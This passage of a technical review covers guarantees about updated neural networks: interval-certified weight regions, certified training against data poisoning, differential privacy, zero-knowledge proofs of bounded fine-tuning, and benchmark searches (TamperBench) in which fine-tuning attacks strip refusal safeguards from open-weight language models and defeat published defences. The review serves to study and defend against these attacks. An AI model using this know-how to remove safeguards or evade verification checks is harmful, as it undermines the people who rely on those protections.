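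The difficulty is that unknown weights multiply each other. Suppose one layer computes h = w₁·x and the next computes w₂·h. The output is linear in x when the weights are fixed, but it contains the product w₁·w₂ when both weights are unknown. Existing exact verifiers depend on the linear form, so they can't simply treat the weights as extra variables. Wurm also shows that no compact reformulation can restore that form unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different are in fact equal.

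The problem remains when the box is narrower, because the result still holds when the intervals shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. The result also holds for a single fixed input, so the provider could face the problem when checking one post.

The hardness proof relies on using some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when each weight appears only once, or when only one weight varies. The result is also worst-case, so particular networks may be easy to check. IBP avoids the hardness by sometimes failing to certify a safe box. The hate-speech experiments avoid it because they have one uncertain layer and fixed embeddings, so two unknown weights are never multiplied together.

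### Attempts to reach transformers and LoRA

Several papers from 2026 try to extend guarantees to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) uses a ball of weights instead of a box. If a model's safety score is a margin m above the limit, and a weight change of size 1 can lower the score by at most L (the Lipschitz constant), every model within distance m/L of the original is safe.

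Scrivens derives a formula for L when LoRA changes a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, the resulting ball is large enough for about 2.3 training steps. That number appears too high because the published radii match a calculation that leaves out the derivation's factor for how much the unchanged later layers can amplify a change.

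An experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimated L from sampled weight changes instead of proving it. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 models sampled inside the ball passed, but so did 92 of 100 outside it. The test therefore gives little evidence that the ball's edge was in the right place, and this definition of safety has little to do with harm.

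The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for 200 steps. When a step moved the weights outside the current ball, the procedure tested the model on harmful prompts and, if it passed, drew a new ball around it. With ten prompts, all 42 checks passed. With 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed and the final model was unsafe. Either the run kept an update that had failed its check, or one of the balls contained an unsafe model.

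A possible explanation is that the radius allowed the safety score to fall by 1.0, while the longer test counted a final score of 0.98 as unsafe. L was again only an estimate. The paper's proved bounds cover only small controllers for simulated movement, with up to 17,408 parameters.

LoRA also complicates boxes. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) notes that protecting each of LoRA's two matrices separately doesn't impose exact limits on the final weights. A provider could clip the combined change instead, but the result may no longer be low-rank. For example, a change with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, but clipping its entries at 3 turns the 4 into a 3 and raises the rank to two.

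Other work uses similar language for different claims:

- **Safety regions.** *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines methods that rank weights or other components by their importance to safety and call the highest-scoring ones a safety region. This identifies which components seem to matter. It doesn't prove that a model stays safe when the others change.
- **Unchanged files.** *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lets a language model keep learning without changing its released 4-bit file, which stores the weights in coarse, rounded form. It proves that training can't leave the region that corresponds to that file. How much the model learns and forgets there is a matter of measurement.
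- **Average guarantees.** A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of models drawn at random from a distribution over weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calculates such bounds for LoRA-tuned models that judge whether text is harmful, including Llama Guard. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives them for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and warns that they don't show that every LoRA-adapted model generalises. With an average error of 5 percent, one drawn model in twenty could be wrong every time.

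When weight regions are combined, the result also needs a new check, even if all the original regions were found safe. This applies to *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), which uses IBP on weight regions from several parties who train separately and then merge their results.

### From average accuracy to rare harm

Even a tight certificate for 95 percent accuracy would give little assurance about events that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot giving working instructions for a weapon. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that N independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So N tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

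Ten thousand clean tests therefore support a limit of 0.03 percent. A limit of one in a million requires about three million tests, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. The ten prompts in the Qwen experiment were far too few: a model that passes all ten could still fail on up to 26 percent of similar prompts. (The 3/N approximation is too rough for so small a sample, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

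The rule also works for a box of weights fixed in advance, if a proof replaces the test on each new example. An example then counts as a failure if IBP's bound is too loose for the proof to succeed. The Hoeffding margin is much less suitable for rare harms, because certifying a one-in-a-million limit with it would require about 1.5 trillion examples.

A developer can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the others can't lead to the harm. A limit of one harmful answer per million requests allows a 1 percent failure rate on the dangerous ones, which takes only 300 tests with no failures to establish. The developer must know how common dangerous requests are, and the test requests must resemble the real ones. Neither limit protects against a user who searches for a prompt that produces the harm and keeps using it.

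Anisimov and colleagues' grid-world results show that an average over cases can also misrepresent the harm. In one game, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new map, it chose unsafe moves in 12 percent of the original map's dangerous positions, and 90 percent of its games on that map were unsafe. In another game, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, fine-tuning left unsafe choices in 7 percent of dangerous positions, but every game was safe because the agent never reached those positions. An evaluator who only watched those games would have missed the unsafe choices. Agents whose updates stayed inside the certified region made no unsafe choices in either game and earned the same reward on the new task as agents fine-tuned without that constraint.

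### What a specification for refusal or honesty would need

Safety is unusually easy to specify in the grid worlds, because a program can list every dangerous position. The agent's choices also involve no randomness, because it always takes its highest-rated move.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nobody can list every harmful answer it might write, but a developer could avoid needing such a list by requiring one fixed refusal. Suppose that refusal is ten tokens long, including an end marker to prevent the model from refusing and then complying. If every model in the box gives each correct token a probability of at least 0.999, each model produces the whole refusal at least 99 percent of the time. All other answers, harmful or not, have a combined probability of at most 1 percent.

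IBP could in principle bound these probabilities, since the request and the refusal are fixed. But a model that refused in different words would fail the specification, and a proof for one request wouldn't cover a rephrased version. The developer would also need a second specification for harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass the first.

Honesty is harder to specify because a test with known answers measures only whether a model is right, and a mistaken model and a lying one can give the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, a developer needs some measure of what the model internally represents as true. If that measure reads the model's internal activity, an update could make it unreliable by changing that activity. The certificate would then have to show that the measure still works throughout the box.

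A narrower specification could require the model to give the same answer to a factual question whether or not the user reveals a preferred answer. This needs no measure of belief, but it compares two outputs from the same model. IBP would calculate a separate range for each output, as if two different models from the box had produced them, so it could fail to certify a model that always answers consistently.

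## Guarantees about the training process and the size of the change

With a safe box, the provider can train a patch by any method and then clip the weights back into the box, but clipping can undo part of what the patch has learned. A provider that would rather not clip needs another way to know what weights training could produce. A client who can't see the weights needs evidence of how much the provider changed them.

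### Following every possible training run at once

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for certifying training runs whose data may contain errors or have been sabotaged. The method, which *Abstract Gradient Training* later extended, runs alongside ordinary training and computes lower and upper bounds on each weight that hold for every permitted version of the dataset.

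At each step, ordinary training calculates a gradient for every example in a batch, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It averages these gradients, multiplies the average by a learning rate α, and subtracts the result from the weights. The certified version calculates a range for each gradient instead. It carries ranges forward through the network with IBP, and then carries ranges for the gradients back from the loss to the first layer. If someone may have altered up to n examples, it finds the n alterations that would shift the average furthest, separately for each weight. The ends then move like this:

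new lower end = old lower end − α · (highest possible average gradient)

new upper end = old upper end − α · (lowest possible average gradient)

Someone who can replace a post with anything could cause a gradient of any size. To cover that case, the provider has to change the training itself by clipping every entry of each example's gradient at a limit κ.

When training ends, every reachable model lies in one box, and IBP can bound the errors of all of them. The provider can also compare this box with a certified LID. If the box lies entirely inside the LID, every permitted dataset leads to a safe model, so no clipping is needed.

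### Why the reachable box keeps growing

Take a model with one weight, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

θ ← θ − 0.5(θ − m)

Here m is the value that the data favour, and the provider knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each step moves the weight halfway to m, so after three steps it equals 0.875m. The interval method gives a much wider range:

| Step | Exact range | Exact width | Interval range | Interval width |
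|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 to 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.300 to 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.250 to 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.350 to 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.200 to 0.675 | 0.475 |

The exact width never exceeds 0.2, however long training lasts. The interval width grows by 50% plus 0.1 at every step and passes 11 after ten steps. If the safe region for this weight ran from 0.3 to 0.6, three steps of training would always leave the weight inside it, but the interval method couldn't prove this.

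This is the wrapping effect again, because the weight appears twice in the rule and the interval method treats each appearance as a separate number. In this example, rewriting the rule as 0.5θ + 0.5m would make the intervals exact. The gradient of a deep network depends on its weights in a far more complicated way and generally can't be rewritten like this.

The box also can never shrink under the update formulas, because each step adds α times the width of the gradient's range to the width of the weight's range. Real training runs on slightly different datasets may converge to nearly the same model, but the calculated box still gets wider.

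Suppose the provider trains on batches of 1,000 posts, allows for 50 arbitrary replacements, clips gradients at 1 and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The replacements alone add at least 0.1 × 2 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.01 to every weight's interval at each step, so after 100 steps each interval is at least 1 wide. With batches of 10,000 posts, that minimum falls to 0.1. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Their method also allows for n altered examples in every batch, even if the provider believes there are only n in the whole dataset.

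### What certified training has covered

In the most relevant experiments, researchers fine-tuned part of a network. In one, they trained a small network to recognise abnormal retinal scans without showing it the rarest abnormality, drusen. They then trained its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen, and calculated the accuracy they could guarantee if some labels were wrong. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 scans per batch could be mislabelled, a fifth of the drusen scans. In another, they fine-tuned the last layers of a car-steering network on a video with difficult lighting, and the guaranteed error rose quickly as they allowed larger errors in the labels.

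Changing how the model works can give stronger guarantees. Deep partition aggregation splits the training data among many models and combines their predictions by vote, so an altered example can affect only one vote. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, it gave better guarantees than the interval method in every comparison. It needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the interval method took seconds and certified a single ordinary model.

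In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision the intervals lose. They trained a ten-weight classifier on 128 points and allowed one flipped label. The interval method took about two seconds and gave ten intervals with a total width of 339.7. They also wrote the whole training run as one optimisation problem, with an equation for every step, and gave it to a commercial solver. This reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. They then tried every possible flip and found that some flip reached each end of each of these intervals.

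That check is easy with one flip, but there are more than 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) solved such cases by adding the final test to the optimisation problem, so that the solver searches directly for the dataset that causes the most test errors. Any altered dataset the solver finds is a working attack, and its upper limit on the damage is a valid certificate even if the solver stops before finding the exact answer. Within an hour, it found the exact answer for up to five flipped labels, while earlier methods could guarantee only 0 percent accuracy on the same problems. All the models in these tests had a single linear layer, and each result again holds for only one random seed.

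These guarantees don't help much with June's slang, but they are better suited to deletion requests. If users can ask the provider to remove their posts from the training data, the next dataset will be the present one minus some posts. Sosnin and colleagues suggest training with bounds that cover the removal of any n examples, then certifying individual predictions that no such removal could change. The provider could keep answering the queries with certified predictions while up to n requests accumulate. Of the four kinds of alteration they compared, removal gave the tightest bounds because it introduces no unknown data.

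### Differential privacy limits the effect of a few records

Certified training fixes every random choice, and its guarantee holds with certainty for every dataset in a given set. Differential privacy deliberately makes training random and limits how much the probabilities of its outcomes can depend on any one record. It was originally meant to stop anyone from learning about a person from a model trained on that person's data. A common method limits the size of each example's gradient, as above, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

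The strict form of the definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set F of possible models,

P(training on D′ gives a model in F) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D gives a model in F)

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. For ten changed records, applying the inequality ten times gives a factor of e^(10ε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this reasoning to prove that an attacker who can alter only k records can't reduce the gap between the result and the attacker's aim below a fixed fraction of its original value.

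For the provider, let F be the set of classifiers that mislabel more than 5 percent of posts from the agreed mix. Suppose that training on D produces a classifier in F 1 percent of the time. If ε is 0.1 and someone changes ten records, that chance rises to at most e × 1 percent, or about 2.7 percent. This bound holds however harmful the ten changes are, provided that whoever makes them can't see the random noise first.

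Both percentages are probabilities over the randomness in training, before the run starts. They aren't the share of posts that a classifier gets wrong, and they don't describe a finished classifier, which either belongs to F or doesn't. The provider must also define F independently of the changed records. For instance, it can't define F afterwards as the set of models that repeat whatever the new posts contained.

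The provider would need separate evidence for the 1 percent figure. By the 3/N rule, it would have to train about 300 classifiers on D, each with different random noise, and find that all of them met the limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the datasets differ in more records. With 20 changed records the limit is 7.4 percent, and with 46 it is about 99 percent. A monthly patch with thousands of new posts changes far too many records for the guarantee to cover. A smaller ε covers more changes but requires more noise. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) compares ε values of 0.01 and 0.1 on simple models. With one record in a thousand altered, guaranteed accuracy was always higher at 0.01, but accuracy on clean test data was always higher at 0.1.

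Large language models can now have guarantees of this kind. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was at the time the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests found no memorised training text, but the model was less capable than models trained without the guarantee.

Many practical methods use a looser definition, which adds a small constant to the right side of the inequality. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the formula for how this constant grows with several changes. For ten changes at an ε of 0.1, it grows about sixteenfold, so a constant of one in a million would barely affect the 2.7 percent. The paper's guarantee covers whole users instead of single records. The provider might prefer this, since a troll who submits 500 posts would count as one change, but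 hiding the influence of 500 posts generally takes more noise than hiding the influence of one.

### A bound that depends on the finished model

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, try to preserve a language model's refusals of harmful requests while it trains on problems it generates. Without protection, the refusal rates of three small models fell from 96 to 99 percent to about 70 to 75 percent after 500 training steps.

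The method first uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that express a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then picks out the features that contribute most to refusals on harmful prompts, between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the total. During training, a penalty called the anchor loss measures how far these features' activity has moved from its original values.

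Switching off the selected features in one model cut its refusal rate from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while rescaling a random set of the same size had no consistent effect. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95 percent, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as models trained without it. After 500 steps, a nine-billion-parameter model refused 98.5 percent of harmful requests with the penalty and 69.9 percent without it. Too strong a penalty can cause problems. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and for 0.8 it reports only that the model refused fewer than 18 percent of harmless requests.

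The paper also proves that if the finished model's anchor loss is at most a, its average probability of refusing harmful prompts differs from the original model's by at most C√a, for some constant C.

This guarantee covers a range of updates, namely all models with an anchor loss of at most a, but the developer can't know before training whether a future model will be in that range. The penalty discourages a high anchor loss without ruling it out. A corollary assumes a penalty weight that keeps the loss below a throughout training, but the paper gives no way to find such a weight in advance. The method also has no step comparable to clipping that would bring a model back into the range. The developer therefore has to measure the anchor loss of each finished model, and at that point it could count the model's refusals directly instead.

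Liu and colleagues never calculate C either. In their proof, C grows with the square root of the number of selected features. With 1,000 features and every other factor equal to 1, C would be about 22. To guarantee that refusals fell by no more than one percentage point, the anchor loss would then have to be below about 0.0000002.

More seriously, the proof treats refusal as approximately a function of the selected features, then proceeds as if this were exact and updates left the function unchanged. In a model with a separate final matrix that turns internal activity into scores for words, an update that changes only this matrix leaves every feature as it was. The anchor loss is then zero, so the theorem implies that refusals can't change, yet the new matrix could make the refusal words almost impossible. The theorem is therefore false as stated, although the experiments still suggest that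 the penalty helps in ordinary training.

*Model Developmental Safety* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) places its requirement directly on the model's behaviour. A new version must strictly preserve the old version's protected capabilities, whereas ordinary continual learning accepts some losses in exchange for a better average. The paper expresses this requirement as constraints on training: the new model must do no worse than the old one on stored examples of each protected task.

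The longer paper on this method, *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024), tests it on an image model that classifies driving scenes. With 4,000 stored examples per protected task, the method's retention ratio was 100 percent in all three experiments, and accuracy on the new task improved. Almost all the established continual-learning methods had a retention ratio of zero. One reached 60 percent when the new task was foggy scenes, but its accuracy on that task did not improve.

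These constraints are easier to trust than the anchor theorem because they don't rely on a link between internal features and behaviour. They still apply to only one finished model at a time, and only to the stored examples. To extend the result to all driving scenes, the developer would need fresh test examples. With 4,000 of them, the Hoeffding margin for the new model's accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points at 99 percent confidence.

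Comparing each version with the one before also lets small losses add up. If each of twelve monthly patches makes the classifier half a point worse without anyone noticing, it ends the year six points worse. The provider can avoid this by always comparing with January's model, or by using a fixed limit such as the 5 percent error rate.

### Proving how a model changed without revealing it

So far, the provider has needed full access to the weights to check anything. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a way to convince an outsider that an update was limited without showing them either model.

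A trusted company releases a base model, someone else fine-tunes it, and a verifier, such as a regulator or a hosting platform, sets a rule about how much fine-tuning may change the model. The company and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment to their model, a short cryptographic value that ties them to specific weights without revealing those weights. The fine-tuner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the difference between the two committed models obeys the rule and reveals nothing else about that difference.

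The rule can limit any of three properties for each weight matrix:

- **Norm.** The square root of the sum of the squared changes stays below a limit R.
- **Rank.** The change is a sum of at most r simple patterns, as in a rank-r LoRA update.
- **Sparsity.** At most k weights changed.

In the rank test, the fine-tuner commits to the simple patterns that it claims add up to the change. The protocol encodes both the change and the patterns as polynomials and compares them at a random point. If the true rank is too high, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of this size agree at a random point with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. The sparsity test similarly compares random weighted sums of the real change with those of the claimed one.

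One test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers. The full proof took about six minutes to produce and about a hundredth of a second to check. It took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for a list of the weight changes. When the rule allowed only rank 4, the proofs failed for every attention layer. The prototype simulated some of its cryptography, so these figures show roughly how time and storage scale, not how a finished product would perform. Shang and colleagues also prove that short proofs depend on structure such as low rank. Without secrecy or computational assumptions, a proof that at most some fixed fraction of the weights changed must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

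The proof applies to the committed weights. A client who uses the model through an interface needs separate evidence that the answers it receives come from those weights.

The proof for the norm test has a mistake. The test gives every change in a matrix a random plus or minus sign, adds up the signed changes, and requires the total to stay below a threshold for each of 40 sets of signs. To show that large changes fail, the proof needs a limit on how often they produce small totals, but the inequality it uses limits how often a total is large.

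With 40 sets of signs and an accepted failure chance of 0.005, the published formula sets the threshold at about 4.4R. An update that moves a single weight by 4R always gives a total of 4R or −4R, so it always passes, although the theorem limits the norm of accepted changes to at most about 1.35R. A change with norm 1.5R, spread evenly over a large matrix, would fail only about 13 percent of the time. The paper reports that it failed in 498 of 500 trials, so the experiment probably used a lower threshold than the formula gives.

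Even so, the test limits how far any single weight can have moved. Suppose one weight moved by more than the threshold. Whatever the other changes add up to, at least one of the two possible signs for this weight puts the total over the threshold. The update therefore fails each set of signs with a probability of at least one half, and passes all 40 with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. An accepted proof shows, with at most that probability of error, that no weight moved by more than 4.4R.

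### When a small change stays inside a safe box

A small change to a model isn't necessarily safe. Shang and colleagues say that their proofs constrain how a model's weights change but don't guarantee that it behaves well. To support a safety claim, such a proof would have to show that the updated model lies in a region certified as safe.

A norm limit of R guarantees that the updated model stays inside a box only if R is no larger than the box's smallest half-width, because the whole change could fall on the weight with the least room. If the base model isn't at the centre of the box, R must instead be no larger than the smallest distance from any weight to either end of its interval. The earlier one-unit classifier had a certified box with half-widths of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so a true norm limit of up to 1/6 would be enough. The published test allows single-weight changes of up to 4.4R, so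 with that test R would have to be below about 0.038.

The mismatch is severe in large matrices. Suppose each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix may move by up to 0.001. An update that moves every weight by the full amount has a norm of about 4.1, but the largest norm limit that guarantees an update stays within the box is 0.001. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move each weight by only about 0.00000024. In the GPT-2 test, the norm limit was 3.0 for each feed-forward matrix. To contain every update within that limit, a safe box would need half-widths of at least 3.0, far more than the typical size of the weights themselves.

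If the box freezes even one weight, no positive limit on the norm of an update can guarantee that the model stays inside the box. A norm limit therefore can't be used with the most useful boxes in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' look-ahead experiments, which froze 82.5 percent of the weights.

A sparsity limit, like a limit on rank, does not bound the size of an update. In the one-unit classifier, an update that changes only the second weight, from 0.75 to −5, meets the strictest useful sparsity limit. But it lowers the example post's score from 1 to −10.5, and the classifier no longer flags the post. Conversely, an update can change every weight and have full rank while staying well inside the box.

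A norm proof fits a ball of weights much better. Scrivens's method certifies such a ball, and a norm limit equal to the ball's radius would show that the update stays inside it. The fine-tuner would have to combine the per-matrix limits into one for the whole model. But the language-model experiments only estimated the radius.

A fine-tuner could also use a general-purpose proof system to show that each weight lies in its interval, but this would require at least one range check per weight. For comparison, Shang and colleagues put a general-purpose proof of just the norm of one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at about 11 hours, and their own test at 19 seconds.

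### Who can enforce the limit

If the provider runs the fine-tuning itself, it doesn't need a proof from anyone, because it can train on the customer's uploaded examples and clip the result to the box before the customer can use it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build this projection into their method. Even a small set of harmful examples can be enough to weaken an unprotected model, but with the projection, such examples can only affect which certified model the customer gets. That model will still meet the specification, though the fine-tuning may not achieve the customer's purpose.

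A provider that controls training can also satisfy the assumptions behind the other guarantees. It can fix the random seed and data order for certified training, or add the noise that differential privacy requires. And it can withhold an update that fails a test of refusals or protected tasks.

Developers lose this control when they release the weights. Clipping is a step in the training program, so anyone who downloads the model can train it with software that doesn't clip. A large enough learning rate can then take the model far outside the box in one step. The certificate still holds for every model in the box, but the models people make may fall outside it.

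Proofs of limited change help only where someone can refuse a model that lacks one. A platform could require a proof before it hosts a fine-tuned model, and a client could require one by contract. A person who runs a modified copy on a private computer needs nobody's approval, so they have no reason to produce a proof.

If the provider published the box along with the weights, a cooperative company that wanted to add a language could still clip its own updates to the box and keep the original guarantee, without seeing the posts that the provider used to certify the box. The company's clients would have to trust it to do the clipping, or ask for a proof that it did.

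A provider may host a model for months and then release it, after which others can update it too. From then on, the provider can keep a promise about future versions only for its own, so any promise to clients about all future versions should specify who makes the updates.

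## Experiments that try to undo safeguards by modifying the model

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't clip other people's updates or demand proof of how far those updates moved the weights. It can still claim that nobody with a given budget can turn the model into a harmful one. Researchers test such claims by modifying the model themselves, as an attacker would, and measuring how harmful it becomes.

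### What a search can establish

The claim is that no model in U, the range of models the attacker could reach within the budget, scores above δ for harmfulness. If researchers produce even one model in U that scores above δ, the claim is false, however many other attempts failed.

If experimenters produce no model that scores above δ, they know only that the worst model in U is at least as bad as the worst one they found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about safety assessments in general and concludes that most tend to underestimate the worst case. Interval bounds err on the safe side by overestimating it.

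Running more attempts doesn't give a useful level of confidence either. Suppose 40 attempts with randomly chosen training settings all fail. By the exact version of the 3/N rule, up to 7.2 percent of settings could still succeed. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 40 random settings would have a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked. In practice, the attempts aren't even random, because a search program picks each one based on earlier results, and all of them use methods the researchers already knew about.

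So a failed search supports the claim only for the kinds of modification, the budget and the number of attempts that the researchers tried.

### TamperBench's search over 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run these searches uniformly. They tested 21 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

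The benchmark uses nine kinds of modification. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data and two on harmless data. The ninth alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights, so it isn't an update in the sense used here. For each pair of model and modification, a program ran 40 trials with different settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

Each trial produced two scores. StrongREJECT rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and the team used 560 of its questions. For each pair, they reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its original MMLU-Pro score. For example, a model that started at 45 percent had to score at least 40.5 percent.

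Without that limit on the drop in accuracy, the search favours models that comply with every request but answer few questions correctly. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent. The accuracy measurement is somewhat noisy. At an accuracy near 45 percent on 560 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, nearly half of the permitted drop.

Every model's worst case exceeded 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of modification did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but an attacker would hardly need to know which, because all six kinds that used harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. With a tolerance of 0.5, the claim would have failed for every model.

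A smaller check with 30 trials per search suggests that larger models are no better at resisting the removal of safeguards. Under the same kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

The scores depend on which judge is used. When Hossain and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a smaller model trained to imitate it, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across malicious modifications fell from 0.85 to 0.76. A developer who promises to stay below some δ therefore also has to specify the judge.

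### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data simulate a developer adapting a model in good faith. They also raised harmfulness, but much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35 across the two. CRL, one of the five hardened versions, averaged 0.26, but it was no better than the undefended model against malicious fine-tuning.

The search picked the most harmful of the 40 trials here too. A developer with honest aims doesn't look for the most damaging settings, so 0.35 probably overstates the harm from one ordinary run. Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning are a better guide to typical harm. But if a provider lets customers choose their own settings, a promise about every resulting model has to cover the worst settings they might pick by accident, and the search is the right way to test that promise.

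### What the defences achieved

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make its safeguards survive real ones. TamperBench tested the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released. Its worst case under attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

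Part of this loss came from formatting, because the TAR model did not give an answer letter in 22 percent of its responses. When a language model graded the content of the answers instead, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the original.

The gain of 0.12 is hard to interpret because the model also lost ability. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model can score lower without refusing more often. The limit on capability loss doesn't correct for this, because it is measured from each model's own score. An attacker who modified the TAR model only had to preserve 90 percent of an already low score of 0.18.

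Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, each to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was at least 0.70. The CTRL method itself may not have caused the drop in scores, since plain fine-tuning on the same mix of data led to a similar drop.

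### A test with a smaller budget

Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so the team also tried a weaker attack, LoRA fine-tuning for at most 64 training steps on data that was at most 2 percent harmful. They first searched for the strongest attack of this kind on each undefended model, then tuned the defence's settings against that attack. Finally, they searched again for attacks on the defended model, so that the defence wasn't tested only against the attack it had been tuned to resist.

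The best result came from Booster, a defence that trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning steps have less effect. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the base version of Llama-3-8B it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. A variant of TAR reduced harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. No defence worked against the full-strength attack, after which harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every combination of model and defence.

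The Booster result shows only that LoRA fine-tuning within those two limits raised one model's harmfulness to no more than 0.07 in a 40-trial search. The protection fails somewhere between the weak attack and the strong one, but the experiment doesn't show whether that happens at 100 steps, 1,000 steps or some other point.

Even so, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use such a claim, because it can limit the number of steps and screen the data. It would need to count steps across all of a customer's jobs, since twenty jobs of 64 steps add up to 1,280. It would also need to keep the harmful share of the data below 2 percent, but Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which disguised harmful data got past this kind of screening.

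### Why reported resistance shrinks under outside testing

The failures in TamperBench fit an older pattern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review of the field, notes that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other groups attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens.

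Part of that gap may come from comparing examples with steps. With batches of 16, resistance to 10,000 examples is resistance to 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues describe the same finding using steps for both figures, which may overstate the drop.

TAR was designed to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), two later papers found that it struggled against fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Those papers are *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* gives these findings as its reason for leaving TAR out of its own comparison.

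According to Casper and colleagues, a likely cause is that methods such as TAR train the model against a narrow class of attacks, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of attack can fail against another. Results also change with the learning rate and other settings. An inventor who tries a few settings and sees the defence hold has tested only a small part of U.

They also doubt that the number of steps is a good measure of the time and money an attacker needs. Thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could multiply the required steps by ten and still deter nobody. The difficulty of getting suitable training data might matter more, but they consider that an open question. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a claim of resistance is of little use unless it specifies the attacker's budget.

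### Removing dangerous material before training

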